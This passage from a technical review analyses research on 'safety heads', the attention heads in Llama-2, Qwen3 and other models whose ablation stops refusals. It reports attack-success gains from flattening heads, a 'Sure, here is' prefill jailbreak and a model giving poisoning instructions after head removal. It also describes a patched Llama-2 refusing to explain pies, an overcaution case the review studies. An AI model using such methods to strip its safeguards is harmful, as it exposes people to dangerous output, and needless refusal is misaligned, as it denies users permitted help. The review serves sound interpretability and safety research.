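| Comply | 0.04 | 0.90 | −0.125 | 0.05 | −0.009 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.016 | 0.90 | −0.045 |
| **Total** | | | **2.66** | | **2.74** |

Head B gets the higher score. The formula weights each outcome by its probability in the intact model, so nearly all of the score comes from the lost refusals, and where that probability moved has little effect.

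The score can be high even when the model still refuses. Suppose the intact model opens its refusals with "I" 90 per cent of the time and "Sorry" 5 per cent, and disrupting a head swaps the two figures. The score is then 2.46, although the model refuses as often as before.

Ships is only used to pick candidate heads, however. Zhou and colleagues then disrupted those heads, had the model generate answers and measured the attack success rate, so a head like B would still have to pass a second test.

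### Scoring a whole dataset, and the Sahara search

A head may score high on one request and do little on others. For a score that covers a whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues record the model's last-layer activations for every harmful request and stack them into a matrix $M$ with one row per request. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into $M = U\Sigma V^{T}$, where the leading columns of $U$ capture the main patterns across the requests. Repeating the procedure with head $h$ disrupted gives a second matrix, $U_h$. The dataset score is the sum of the angles between the two sets of leading columns:

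$$\text{Ships}(Q,h) = \sum_{r=1}^{r_{\text{main}}} \arccos \sigma_r\!\left(U^{T} U_h\right),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value and each matrix keeps only its first $r_{\text{main}}$ columns.

The dataset score has a different weakness, because $U$ depends only on how the activations for different requests relate to one another. If disrupting a head rotated all the activations together, from a region that leads to refusal into one that leads to compliance, the score would be zero, whereas it would be high if the disruption made the model mix up the requests. In principle, the score therefore favours heads that help the model tell requests apart, which is roughly what a reading head does.

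Sahara, short for Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, uses this score to build a group of heads. It picks the head with the highest score, keeps that head disrupted, scores the others again, adds the one that scores highest, and repeats, typically stopping at five heads or fewer. Finding a group of three in Llama-2 takes about 3,000 scores, whereas checking every trio would take about 178 million. In their slides, Zhou and colleagues treat finding the exact best combination as impossible, so Sahara's groups are good guesses.

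### Disrupting the attention and shrinking the output

Zhou and colleagues disrupted heads in two ways. Undifferentiated attention, the uniform-attention ablation described earlier, multiplies the head's query or key matrix by a tiny number, so the token at position $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to itself and to each token before it. Scaling contribution multiplies the value matrix by a tiny number instead. The head's attention pattern stays the same, but its output shrinks almost to nothing, so this is effectively zero ablation.

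Zhou and colleagues made attention uniform in the single highest-scoring head, which raised the average attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.04 to 0.64 over three sets of harmful requests. They chose the head separately for each request, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of any one head. They identified head 2-26 in a separate experiment, where they disrupted all 1,024 heads one at a time and found that 2-26 mattered most.

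The dataset-level results are the better evidence about a fixed head. The table gives the change in attack success rate for groups of one, three and five heads. It includes Vicuna-7b-v1.5, another chat model built on the same base model as Llama-2-7b-chat.

| Model | Disruption | Requests | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Uniform attention | Malicious Instruct | +0.63 | +0.72 | +0.66 |
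| Llama-2-7b-chat | Uniform attention | JailbreakBench | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Output scaled down | Malicious Instruct | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Output scaled down | JailbreakBench | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Uniform attention | Malicious Instruct | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Uniform attention | JailbreakBench | +0.24 | +0.41 | +0.36 |
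| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Output scaled down | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | Output scaled down | JailbreakBench | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.05 |

In Llama-2, one head accounts for most of the effect of making attention uniform, while scaling down the head's output does almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the request, and that uniform attention prevents this. They attribute scaling's weak effect to redundancy, with other parameters maintaining the head's influence.

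Redundancy doesn't explain the contrast, though. If other heads can compensate when 2-26 writes nothing, they should also be able to compensate when it writes something uninformative, unless that output is itself harmful. Under uniform attention, the head still adds a blend of everything read so far to the vector at every position, and about thirty later layers take that blend as input.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2-26 is one of several previous-token heads. If its output is scaled down, each position still gets the identity of the previous token from the other heads. If its attention is made uniform, each position gets that same information from the other heads, but also gets an average of all the earlier tokens from 2-26. This could easily disrupt the model more than scaling does, even though the head carries no information about harm in either case. The same would be true if 2-26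 were a harm detector with backups, so the difference between the two interventions doesn't show which kind of head it is. It does suggest that Llama-2 can refuse without the head's output, and that the averaged output that replaces it is what stops the refusals.

This argument assumes that both methods disrupted the same head, but they may have disrupted different ones. Zhou and colleagues also ranked heads separately under each method, and the two top-ten lists for Llama-2 hardly overlap. Scaling had more effect when they chose heads separately for each request, raising the attack success rate on JailbreakBench by 0.45 with four heads per request. In Vicuna, scaling had about as much effect as uniform attention on one of the two sets of requests. Measuring the attack success rate with only head 2-26 zeroed would settle the matter for Llama-2.

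### Filters and keywords

To account for possible garbled output, Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if it had fewer than 32 tokens, out of a maximum of 128, or if it kept repeating the same string. They also counted it as a refusal if it contained any of about forty words and phrases. They made this list longer than those in earlier work after checking the outputs by hand, because the disrupted model phrased its refusals differently.

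These rules make the result much stronger. Short or repetitive nonsense would inflate a plain count of missing refusal phrases, but under these rules it lowers the attack success rate. This probably explains the decline from three heads to five in the Llama-2 rows, since Zhou and colleagues report that removing too many heads makes the model produce meaningless strings. The keyword list is also strict. It includes "However", "In fact", "illegal" and "responsible", so a detailed harmful answer that ends with a warning about the law counts as a refusal. The true share of requests that the model no longer refused may therefore be higher than 0.64.

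The rules exclude a model that can't write, but not one that misreads the request and answers fluently, which is the more worrying possibility with a head this early in the network. For example, one request in Malicious Instruct asks how to use subliminal messaging to make someone do what you want. If the disrupted model failed to process the second half and wrote a hundred sensible tokens about advertising, the answer would pass both filters, contain no keyword and count as a successful attack.

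Keyword judging can also overcount refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed increasing numbers of heads from Qwen-7B-Chat. With 50 heads removed, no replies began "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", but 36 per cent did with 150 removed and 46 per cent with 200. Zhou and colleagues' keyword list includes "I'm sorry", so it would count all of these replies as refusals. Huang and colleagues read them as a sign of confusion, and used a judge model, Llama Guard 3, to decide whether answers were harmful.

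### Leaving out the system prompt

Chat models usually receive a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's request. Zhou and colleagues left it out when searching for safety heads. They gave the model either the bare request or a minimal template that marks where the query ends and the answer begins. They reasoned that a model may refuse because its system prompt tells it to, and that following instructions in the prompt is a form of in-context learning. With a system prompt, they might therefore have mistaken in-context learning heads for safety heads.

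Two base models with no safety training, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, refused almost everything when given safety instructions and a few example exchanges. The highest attack success rate on any of the datasets was 0.05. Text in the prompt can evidently produce refusals without safety training, so leaving such text out removes a confounder.

Testing without a system prompt doesn't control for every general-purpose head. The model has no standing instructions to follow, but it must still join word pieces, work out which word modifies which, and keep track of the subject while it answers. A previous-token head does the same work on a bare ten-word request as on a long prompt.

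Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama-2 with its official template and default system prompt, which tells it to be a helpful assistant. The intact model answered none of the harmful requests. After they disrupted the safety head with uniform attention, the attack success rate could exceed 0.3. This effect is about half the size of the one without a system prompt, but it shows that the head also matters in conditions closer to normal use.

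With a longer system prompt that explicitly told the model to stay harmless, the disrupted model returned part of that prompt instead of refusing or answering the request in the examples that Zhou and colleagues selected. They describe the model as having crashed under conflicting instructions. A model that had lost only its sense of harm should have answered, so these examples suggest broader damage. They also suggest that the damage isn't a loss of copying, since the model reproduced part of its prompt. But a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

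### Harmless tasks and what they can detect

To check for general damage, Zhou and colleagues disrupted Llama-2-7b-chat's safety heads and tested the model on five standard question sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to), and ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA (both school science). The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no solved examples. Scores fell only a little. The researchers also compared these scores with those of models pruned by SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods that delete many of a model's weights while trying to preserve its abilities. The disrupted model usually scored higher than the pruned models when the disruption made the heads' attention uniform, and about the same when it scaled down their output.

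Without the comparison, "a small loss" would have no meaning. The comparison also shows that a general collapse of language ability is very unlikely. BoolQ and RTE require the model to read a passage, so the disrupted model has kept at least some of its ability to read.

However, zero-shot questions are poor at detecting the loss of induction. When Crosbie and Shutova removed the strongest induction heads from Llama-3-8B, zero-shot accuracy on BoolQ and RTE barely changed, although the same kind of removal greatly reduced performance on the letter tasks described earlier. Removing an induction head could therefore have little effect on at least two of Zhou and colleagues' five tests.

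The tests also differ in format. Multiple-choice evaluations generally compare the probabilities that the model gives to a few listed answers, while a refusal test requires the model to write a free-form answer of up to 128 tokens. Damage that builds up over a long answer could therefore affect the refusal test without changing the multiple-choice scores.

### Evidence for a general role and for a specific one

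The best evidence for specificity comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment on all 1,024 heads. They flattened the attention of each head in turn, so every other head, including the other 31 in its layer, serves as a control for 2-26. Flattening most heads had a negligible effect on refusal, so uniform attention isn't destructive in itself. The heads that did matter were also the same on JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. But a model with a few essential reading heads would produce the same results, since a head that every prompt depends on would matter on both sets of requests.

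Zhou and colleagues stress that one head makes up about 0.006 per cent of the model's parameters, and that three heads match the effect of earlier methods that alter around 5 per cent. This shows how precisely they located a point of failure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the head is specific to safety, because even a tiny component can serve everything downstream of it.

They also tested what they call course correction, in which a model begins to comply and then refuses partway through. They forced each answer to begin with "Sure, here is", a simple jailbreak. On AdvBench, a third set of harmful requests, this alone gave an attack success rate of 0.35. Uniform attention alone gave 0.59, and the two together gave 0.68. The disruption therefore affects more than the first word of the answer. After a compliant opening, the disrupted model was less likely to refuse, and it still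 wrote text long and varied enough to pass the filters. This behaviour would fit either a model that no longer recognises harm or one that has misread the request from the start.

However, Zhou and colleagues also replaced the aligned Llama-2 model's attention parameters with those of the base model, which predate the safety training, and the hybrid refused nearly as reliably as the aligned model. Whatever head 2-26 contributes to refusal was therefore present before safety training, and the changes that turned it into refusals must lie mostly outside the attention layers. The overlap between the top-ten lists for Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna also supports this, since the two models share a base but not their later training.

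Zhou and colleagues take both findings as a sign that pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, shapes a model's safety. That may be right, because a base model has been trained on plenty of text about weapons and crime and could well have learned to represent danger. But pre-training also produces previous-token heads, induction heads and every other general-purpose head, so although the swap rules out a head that safety training built for refusing, it can't distinguish a head that detects danger from one that merely helps the model process text.

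The head's position makes it somewhat more likely that the head helps the model read the text than that it judges harm. Layer 2 is the second or third of 32, depending on where the count starts, so its heads work on vectors that have had little processing. That seems early for judging harm, but a natural place to join word pieces or mark each token with its predecessor. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that previous-token heads are common in the early layers of the models they studied, which included Llama-2-7B. They also found that these heads help the model separate inputs that need different labels. Removing them cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on classification tasks with examples in the prompt from 75.13 to 10.59 per cent, while removing random heads cut it to 48.15 per cent.

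If refusing depends partly on classifying requests as harmful or harmless, losing or corrupting this kind of head could impair refusal. However, the classification tasks were unrelated to safety, and a layer with many previous-token heads may also contain other kinds.

### Looking for the head by other methods and in other models

Huang and colleagues also studied Llama-2-7b-chat, but they ranked its heads by the projection of each head's output at the last token of the request onto the refusal direction. This is the direction in activation space that separates refused from answered requests. Heads 12-0, 12-1, 16-0 and 16-30 ranked near the top for all 50 of their harmful requests, and most of the other leading heads were also in the middle and upper layers.

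This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result. Projecting onto the refusal direction finds heads that write directly to the final position, either toward refusal or, because the score ignores sign, away from it. A head ten layers earlier that supplies information to those heads would score low, however much they depended on it. The two studies are consistent with 2-26 doing something to the input and later heads turning the result into a refusal, but they don't establish what 2-26 does.

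The single-head effect has not clearly carried over to newer models. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, ran Sahara with its default settings and found that the selected heads were scattered over early and late layers. In Huang and colleagues' Llama-3 example, the model gave detailed instructions for poisoning someone's food after they removed 50 heads. When they removed around 200, their models' outputs became too short or incoherent to use.

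*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which Zhou co-authored, gives the clearest figures for a newer model. It criticises heuristic searches for heads as computationally demanding, unstable and prone to picking out isolated parts instead of a complete mechanism. Its own method attaches an on-off switch to each component and uses gradient descent to learn which switches to turn off. In Llama-3.1-8B, turning off 8.89 per cent of the heads (about 91) raised the attack success rate from 0.8 to 60.2 per cent and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69.7 to 59.3.

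It took about ninety heads in Llama-3.1 to produce roughly the effect that one head had in Llama-2, and general ability fell substantially. When Yu and colleagues switched off individual neurons instead, they needed only 0.32 per cent of them to reach 96.1 per cent, with a loss of 5.5 points on MMLU. Intervening on attention heads therefore seems a rather imprecise way to change refusal in Llama-3.1. This agrees with the swap experiment, in which most of the changes from safety training were outside the attention layers.

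*Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit in models that process both images and text. Zeroing the 32 heads whose activations best revealed harmful inputs reduced refusals, but zeroing 64 severely damaged general ability. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that in three newer models, zeroing up to 20 proposed safety heads, chosen by a different criterion, changed at most one refusal, while zeroing random heads changed none.

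These comparisons don't quite test the original result, because switching a head off or zeroing it corresponds to scaling its output down, which had almost no effect at the dataset level in Llama-2 either. A proper replication would flatten the attention of each head in a newer model, one at a time, and count the refusals.

### An unmeasured previous-token score

No published study appears to have measured the previous-token or induction score of head 2-26, so its status as a general-purpose head is untested. Published lists of such heads in Llama-2-7B provide only weak evidence. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of how models learn an altered form of addition from examples, names seven previous-token heads, all in layers 27 to 30, and repeats an earlier list of ten function-vector heads in layers 9 to 16. Head 2-26 is on neither list. Its absence from the second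 is slight evidence that it isn't a function-vector head, but its absence from the previous-token list means little because that list includes only heads that mattered for one arithmetic task.

The function-vector list shows that a single head in this model can easily have more than one role. Head 11-2 is on the list, and Feucht and colleagues also rank it third among Llama-2-7B's token copiers. They found that it attends to the ends of words as well as to the next token, so it may copy whichever unit comes next. Even if head 2-26 had a high previous-token score, it could therefore also have a second function.

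Head 2-26 seems more likely to be a previous-token head or one that joins word pieces than an induction head, among the known types. Induction normally needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and 2-26 has at most two layers before it. A researcher could easily check by computing the two standard scores for this head, then flattening its attention and asking harmless questions whose answers depend on the exact wording of the prompt. If the model started getting those wrong as often as it stopped refusing, it would be hard to justify calling 2-26 a safety head.

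## Heads chosen because they look at a fixed place in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues ranked heads by disrupting them. A cheaper approach is to record where each head attends while the model reads harmful requests, and to pick the heads that attend most to a place thought to matter for safety, such as the system prompt. In its general form, the score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{s \in P(x)} a^{(h)}_{T,s}(x),$$

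where $D$ is a set of harmful requests, $P(x)$ is the chosen place in prompt $x$, $T$ is the position from which the model starts its answer, and $a$ is the attention weight.

Scoring heads by how much attention they put on a fixed place in the prompt favours positional heads, whose attention depends mainly on the position of tokens. Suppose head A puts 90 per cent of its attention on that place for every request, while head B puts 60 per cent there for harmful requests and 10 per cent for harmless ones. On harmful requests alone, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6, although only B's attention depends on the request. Subtracting each head's score on harmless requests leaves 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

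The problem is worse in chat models because their templates put the same markers around every request. A head that always attends to one of these markers, or to the token two places back, will score well whenever that is the position chosen for scoring.

### Attention sinks

The softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put it on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its vector can't contain any information about the request. A head that attends only to that token therefore produces the same output whatever the user asks.

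Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by its average attention to the first token:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{(h)}_{t,1}.$$

They then zeroed heads one at a time in three models and measured accuracy on MMLU. Removing a head with a high sink score hardly ever changed accuracy. Removing one with a low score had more variable effects and sometimes reduced accuracy. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the deeper layers.

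Removing many sink heads together did more damage, but the damage appeared on only some tests. The table shows the results when Sok and colleagues removed the 12.5 per cent of heads with the highest scores, leaving the first and last layers intact. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests, and the maths column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that the model must work through in writing.

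| Model | Multiple choice | Perplexity | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Removing sink heads lowered Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice accuracy by less than one point but its maths accuracy by nearly two thirds. Two other pruning methods hurt its maths even more, so sink heads are among the safer ones to remove. But researchers who removed a similar set of heads in a refusal study and checked only multiple-choice accuracy would wrongly conclude that the removal had done no general damage. Sok and colleagues didn't measure the effect on refusal or toxicity.

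Sink heads can have so little influence because a token contributes to a head's output in proportion to both its attention weight and the size of its value vector. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens tend to have small value vectors. If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10 per cent to a word whose value vector has length 5, the sink contributes 0.09 and the word 0.5. An attention map shows only the weights, so the sink would look like by far the most important token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested the sink's influence by setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head that gave that token more than 75 per cent of its attention. Performance stayed about the same or improved slightly.

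There is some disagreement about whether sinks are idle. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that their value vectors consistently point away from those of other tokens, so attending to a sink suppresses information. If so, zeroing a sink head could strengthen other signals by ending that suppression.

### Refusal heads and the empty thinking span

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used attention patterns to look for "refusal heads" in a reasoning model, which can write out a chain of thought before it answers. Users can turn this thinking off in Qwen3 models. The text then contains an empty thinking span, made up of an opening marker, a blank line and a closing marker.

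Qwen3 models comply with harmful requests more often when they think first. Yan and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, had GPT-4.1 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and counted answers rated 3 or more as misaligned. With thinking on, 22.94 per cent of Qwen3-4B's answers were misaligned, compared with 15.39 per cent with thinking off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 23.12 and 7.63 per cent. They also studied other model families, but looked for refusal heads only in Qwen3-4B.

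To find where in the text the model settles on refusing, Yan and colleagues built a probe, a simple test applied to the model's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors for refused harmful requests, subtracted the average for answered ones, and scored new vectors by their dot product with the difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(x_j^{\text{refused}} - x_j^{\text{answered}}\right), \qquad s(y) = y \cdot d .$$

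The reported figure is the share of test requests that score above a threshold. A second probe, built the same way, separated harmful from harmless requests.

The harmfulness probe worked at every token in both modes, so the model evidently represents something that distinguishes the two sets of requests whether thinking is on or off. The refusal probe worked with thinking off, mainly in later layers and especially at the marker that ends the user's turn and inside the empty span. With thinking on, the scores for refused and answered requests overlapped across the chain of thought, but those scores are averages over many tokens and could hide a difference at a few of them.

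Yan and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the empty span. For each harmful request, they found the token each head attended to most at the start of the answer, with thinking on and with it off. They counted a head as a refusal head if turning thinking off moved this maximum into the empty span. Head 16 in layer 10, for example, moved from the word "assistant" to the span. They describe the most influential of these heads as concentrated in the lower layers, but their plot ranks heads by how many requests showed the shift, not by influence on refusal.

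Finally, *When Thinking Backfires* ablated the selected heads with thinking off and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer. The refusal probe's score at the empty span fell further with the selected heads removed than with the random ones. The paper's project page describes this as a reduction in refusal rates that confirms the heads' causal role in refusal.

The control shows that the result doesn't come merely from intervening in sensitive lower layers, though random heads are a weak comparison for the reasons given earlier. The bigger problem is that the outcome is a probe score, which doesn't measure how many requests the model went on to answer, so the term "refusal rates" overstates the result. Many kinds of damage could move a vector below the threshold without making the model comply.

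### Harmfulness or the template

The selection rule excludes ordinary sink heads, which attend to the first token in both modes, but not heads that attend a fixed distance back. In the example, the most-attended token moves from the 13th to the 17th. Qwen3's standard template for turning thinking off adds four tokens just before the answer: the two markers, the blank line between them and another blank line after them. If a head always attended the same distance back from the end of the prompt, its most-attended token would therefore move by exactly four places. A previous-token head would show this shift on every request, whether harmful or harmless.

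Yan and colleagues chose the heads using only harmful requests. They don't appear to have checked whether the same heads also shift on harmless requests, or whether they shift to a neutral span of equal length, such as four line breaks. Both checks would be easy to run. If the heads shifted just as often on harmless requests, they would be responding to the template. If they also attended to the line breaks, the shift wouldn't depend even on the thinking markers. The researchers had already sorted the harmful requests into refused and answered ones, so they could also have compared how often the shift occurred in each group.

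The paper's fine-tuning experiment suggests that the shift comes from the template. After Qwen3-4B was trained on GSM8K, its misalignment rate rose by 8.70 percentage points. The average probe score at the empty span, measured after layer 22, fell from 0.336 to 0.188. But among the quarter of heads that shifted most often, the share of requests showing the shift fell by only 0.8 per cent. The model became less safe while the supposed refusal heads kept attending to the same place. The heads could have started carrying different information from that place, but if so, their attention pattern is a poor guide to what they do.

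The experiment by Yan and colleagues also doesn't test the attention shift. They selected heads for where the heads attend from the start of the answer, but measured the effect of removing them on the vector at the empty span, which comes earlier. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing a head does at the start of the answer can change that vector. The fall in the probe score must come from something else the same heads do, either at the span or while the model processes the request.

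The second is the order of the layers. The gap between refused and answered requests at the empty span is widest after layer 22, but most of the selected heads are in lower layers. A head in layer 10 reads the span long before that gap appears. It may pick up an earlier form of the signal that the probe doesn't detect, but there is no sign of one in the published results.

These heads may still be relevant to refusal. Turning thinking off makes Qwen3 refuse more, so the template affects refusal somehow, and heads that read the template may well mediate that effect. But a monitor that used these heads to detect harmful requests would mostly detect whether the user had turned thinking off.

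### Comparing attention instead of ranking it

A comparison between two sets of texts removes the constant part of a head's attention. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, did this for attention sinks. For each head they computed what they call sink divergence,

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals}),$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the head's average attention to the sink token. Both sets pair harmful requests with answers, and only the answers differ in kind. A head that attends to the sink equally in both sets scores zero, however strong its attention is.

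About half the heads had positive divergence and half had negative. Zeroing the positive heads made the model less harmful, and zeroing the negative ones made it more harmful. Liu and colleagues conclude that the positive heads contribute to harmful behaviour and the negative ones to refusal. But one sentence in their paper gives the opposite direction, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

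The comparison is also confounded, because harmful answers and refusals differ in length, style and vocabulary as well as in harm. Sok and colleagues found that sink scores fall as texts get longer. Length alone would tend to shift all heads' scores in the same direction, so it doesn't readily explain the even split, but differences in wording could. Refusals are formulaic, and a head that helps with formulaic text might behave differently on them for that reason alone.

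### What attention can show without an intervention

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review a debate over whether attention patterns explain a model's predictions, which predates the search for safety heads. Studies from 2019 found that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and that removing the most-attended tokens often changed little. They conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only an intervention can show whether a pattern drives behaviour.

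*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that works on tables of data. Two heads in the model's first layer had equally concentrated attention, but ablating one had a large effect and ablating the other had almost none. *Attention Is Where You Attack* ranked heads by their attention to the system prompt. As mentioned earlier, zeroing up to 20 heads changed at most one refusal per model, so high attention to safety instructions likewise didn't make those heads necessary.

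If a head gives a token no attention weight, it can't be reading that token directly. If its attention changes when only the harmfulness of the request changes, information about harm, or about something correlated with it, reaches the head. But a head whose attention never changes can still carry information about harm. Earlier layers can gather a summary of the request at a template marker that follows it, and a head that always attends to the marker would pass that summary on.

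Activation patching could test this for the Qwen3 heads. A researcher would run the model on a harmless request, but replace what the selected heads read at the empty span with what they read there on a harmful request that the model refused. If the model then refused the harmless request, the heads would carry something that triggers refusal, even if they always attend to the same place.

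## Comparing matched harmful and harmless requests

Comparing two runs is most informative when the prompts differ as little as possible. For example, "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie" share the same grammar and template. A head that always attends to one template marker, or that helps the model write English, contributes nearly the same amount to both runs, so subtracting one run from the other removes most of that contribution.

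As an idealisation, split the output of head $h$ on request $x$ into a constant part $c_h$, a part $w_h(x)$ that depends on the particular words the head carries over, and a part $r_h(x)$ that depends on whether the request is harmful. For a matched pair, the constant cancels:

$$o_h(x_{\text{harm}}) - o_h(x_{\text{safe}}) = \big[w_h(x_{\text{harm}}) - w_h(x_{\text{safe}})\big] + \big[r_h(x_{\text{harm}}) - r_h(x_{\text{safe}})\big].$$

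The first bracket remains because "bomb" and "pie" are different words, whether or not they refer to something dangerous. Averaging over many pairs removes what is specific to bombs or pies, but not what most of the harmful words have in common, such as naming weapons.

Loosely matched requests can differ in much cruder ways. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computes a "harm direction" by subtracting average activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained how far an instruction projected onto the direction. Of the harmful instructions, 84 per cent ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. The direction may therefore have reflected little more than whether an instruction ended in punctuation.

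### Six heads that made Llama-2 refuse to explain pies

Arditi and colleagues, who later wrote *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran an early set of matched experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. Every request had the form "Tell me how to make a {object}", with 16 harmful objects in one set and 16 harmless ones in the other, and no system prompt. They measured refusal by comparing two logits, the raw scores that the model gives to possible next tokens:

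$$\text{refusal score} = \text{logit}(\text{"Sorry"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"}).$$

This score separated the two sets cleanly. It is also less sensitive to general damage than a score summed over the whole vocabulary, because an ablation that lowers both logits equally leaves the score unchanged.

They then copied activations from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and token position at a time. Some of the large effects were predictable. Replacing the object's vector in an early layer changed the request from a pie to a bomb, and replacing the final token's vector in a late layer overwrote the answer. But they also found a strong effect in layers 5 to 15, at the opening bracket of the marker that ends the user's turn. Replacing the vector there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie.

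Most of this effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out. Patching only those six at the bracket produced a hesitant refusal, and doubling their contribution made the refusal explicit. In one conversation the model declined to help with a pie "or any other food item that can cause harm". When the user objected that pies are harmless, the model apologised but still declined to describe pies high in calories, sugar or fat, even though it was by then running without any intervention.

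The model's refusal was still about a pie, which is evidence against the simplest copying explanation. If the six heads had replaced "pie" with "bomb", the refusal should have been about bombs. However, "pie" was still present at its own position, where later heads could read it. The six heads could have added enough information about "bomb" at the bracket to trigger a refusal, but not enough to change the subject.

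Four of the heads appeared again when Arditi and colleagues varied the prompt template, so the result doesn't depend on one arrangement of tokens. But all the requests concerned dangerous objects, and refusals for other reasons might involve other heads.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Suppressing the same heads on harmful requests barely weakened the model's refusals. The heads' signal is enough to cause a refusal, but the model can refuse without it. Yet Arditi and colleagues could stop refusals by averaging the heads' signal into a single direction and subtracting it from the residual stream in the same layers.

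Redundancy would explain all three results. Suppose the model refuses once it has 5 units of signal along the refusal direction. On a harmful request, the six heads supply 6 units and other components supply 8. Adding the heads' 6 units to a harmless request triggers a refusal. Removing those 6 units on a harmful request leaves 8, so the model still refuses. Subtracting 12 units along the direction, regardless of their source, leaves only 2, which is below the threshold. The Ships score is computed by disrupting one head at a time, so it could easily be low for heads like these.

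Self-repair is another possibility. Under redundancy, the other components go on doing what they did before the ablation. Under self-repair, they change their output in response to it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures this by comparing the total change in a token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

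If a head directly adds 2 units to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have restored 1.5 units. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such repair for many late-layer heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, and finds it across model sizes and families. The repair is imperfect, so an ablation usually still has some effect.

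The first known example came from GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Three "name mover" heads copy the name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares each later component's contribution before their ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$, and gives the component's share of the repair as

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

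Two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the repair. These heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already promoted, so they suppress less once the name movers are removed. Heads with a general function elsewhere in the model can therefore produce self-repair even without a spare copy of the missing mechanism, and this repair may partly explain a null result from an ablation.

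Preventing the later heads from adjusting would help distinguish the two explanations. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) does this by holding backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, then measuring the extra damage. As a control, it applies the same intervention to heads that barely responded to the ablation. If Llama-2 stopped refusing only when its later heads were frozen, self-repair would explain why suppressing the six heads had failed. If it still refused, other heads must have been supplying enough signal from the start.

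### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

Patching every head separately is slow. A cheaper method is to compute a direction associated with refusal and rank the heads by how strongly they write along it. Huang and colleagues ranked Llama-2's heads this way. With $O_h$ as the output of head $h$ at the last token of the request and $r$ as the refusal direction, their score is

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

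Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked instead for heads that work against refusal in reasoning models. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the model's last-layer vectors, then passed each head's contribution through the probe by itself:

$$s_h = W^{T}\Delta h_h + b ,$$

where $\Delta h_h$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if the other heads in its layer wrote nothing, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's parameters. The heads with the lowest scores are "refusal suppression heads".

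Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of dangerous or improper requests with refusals of questions that the model can't answer. Their score subtracts the head's output on a matched control:

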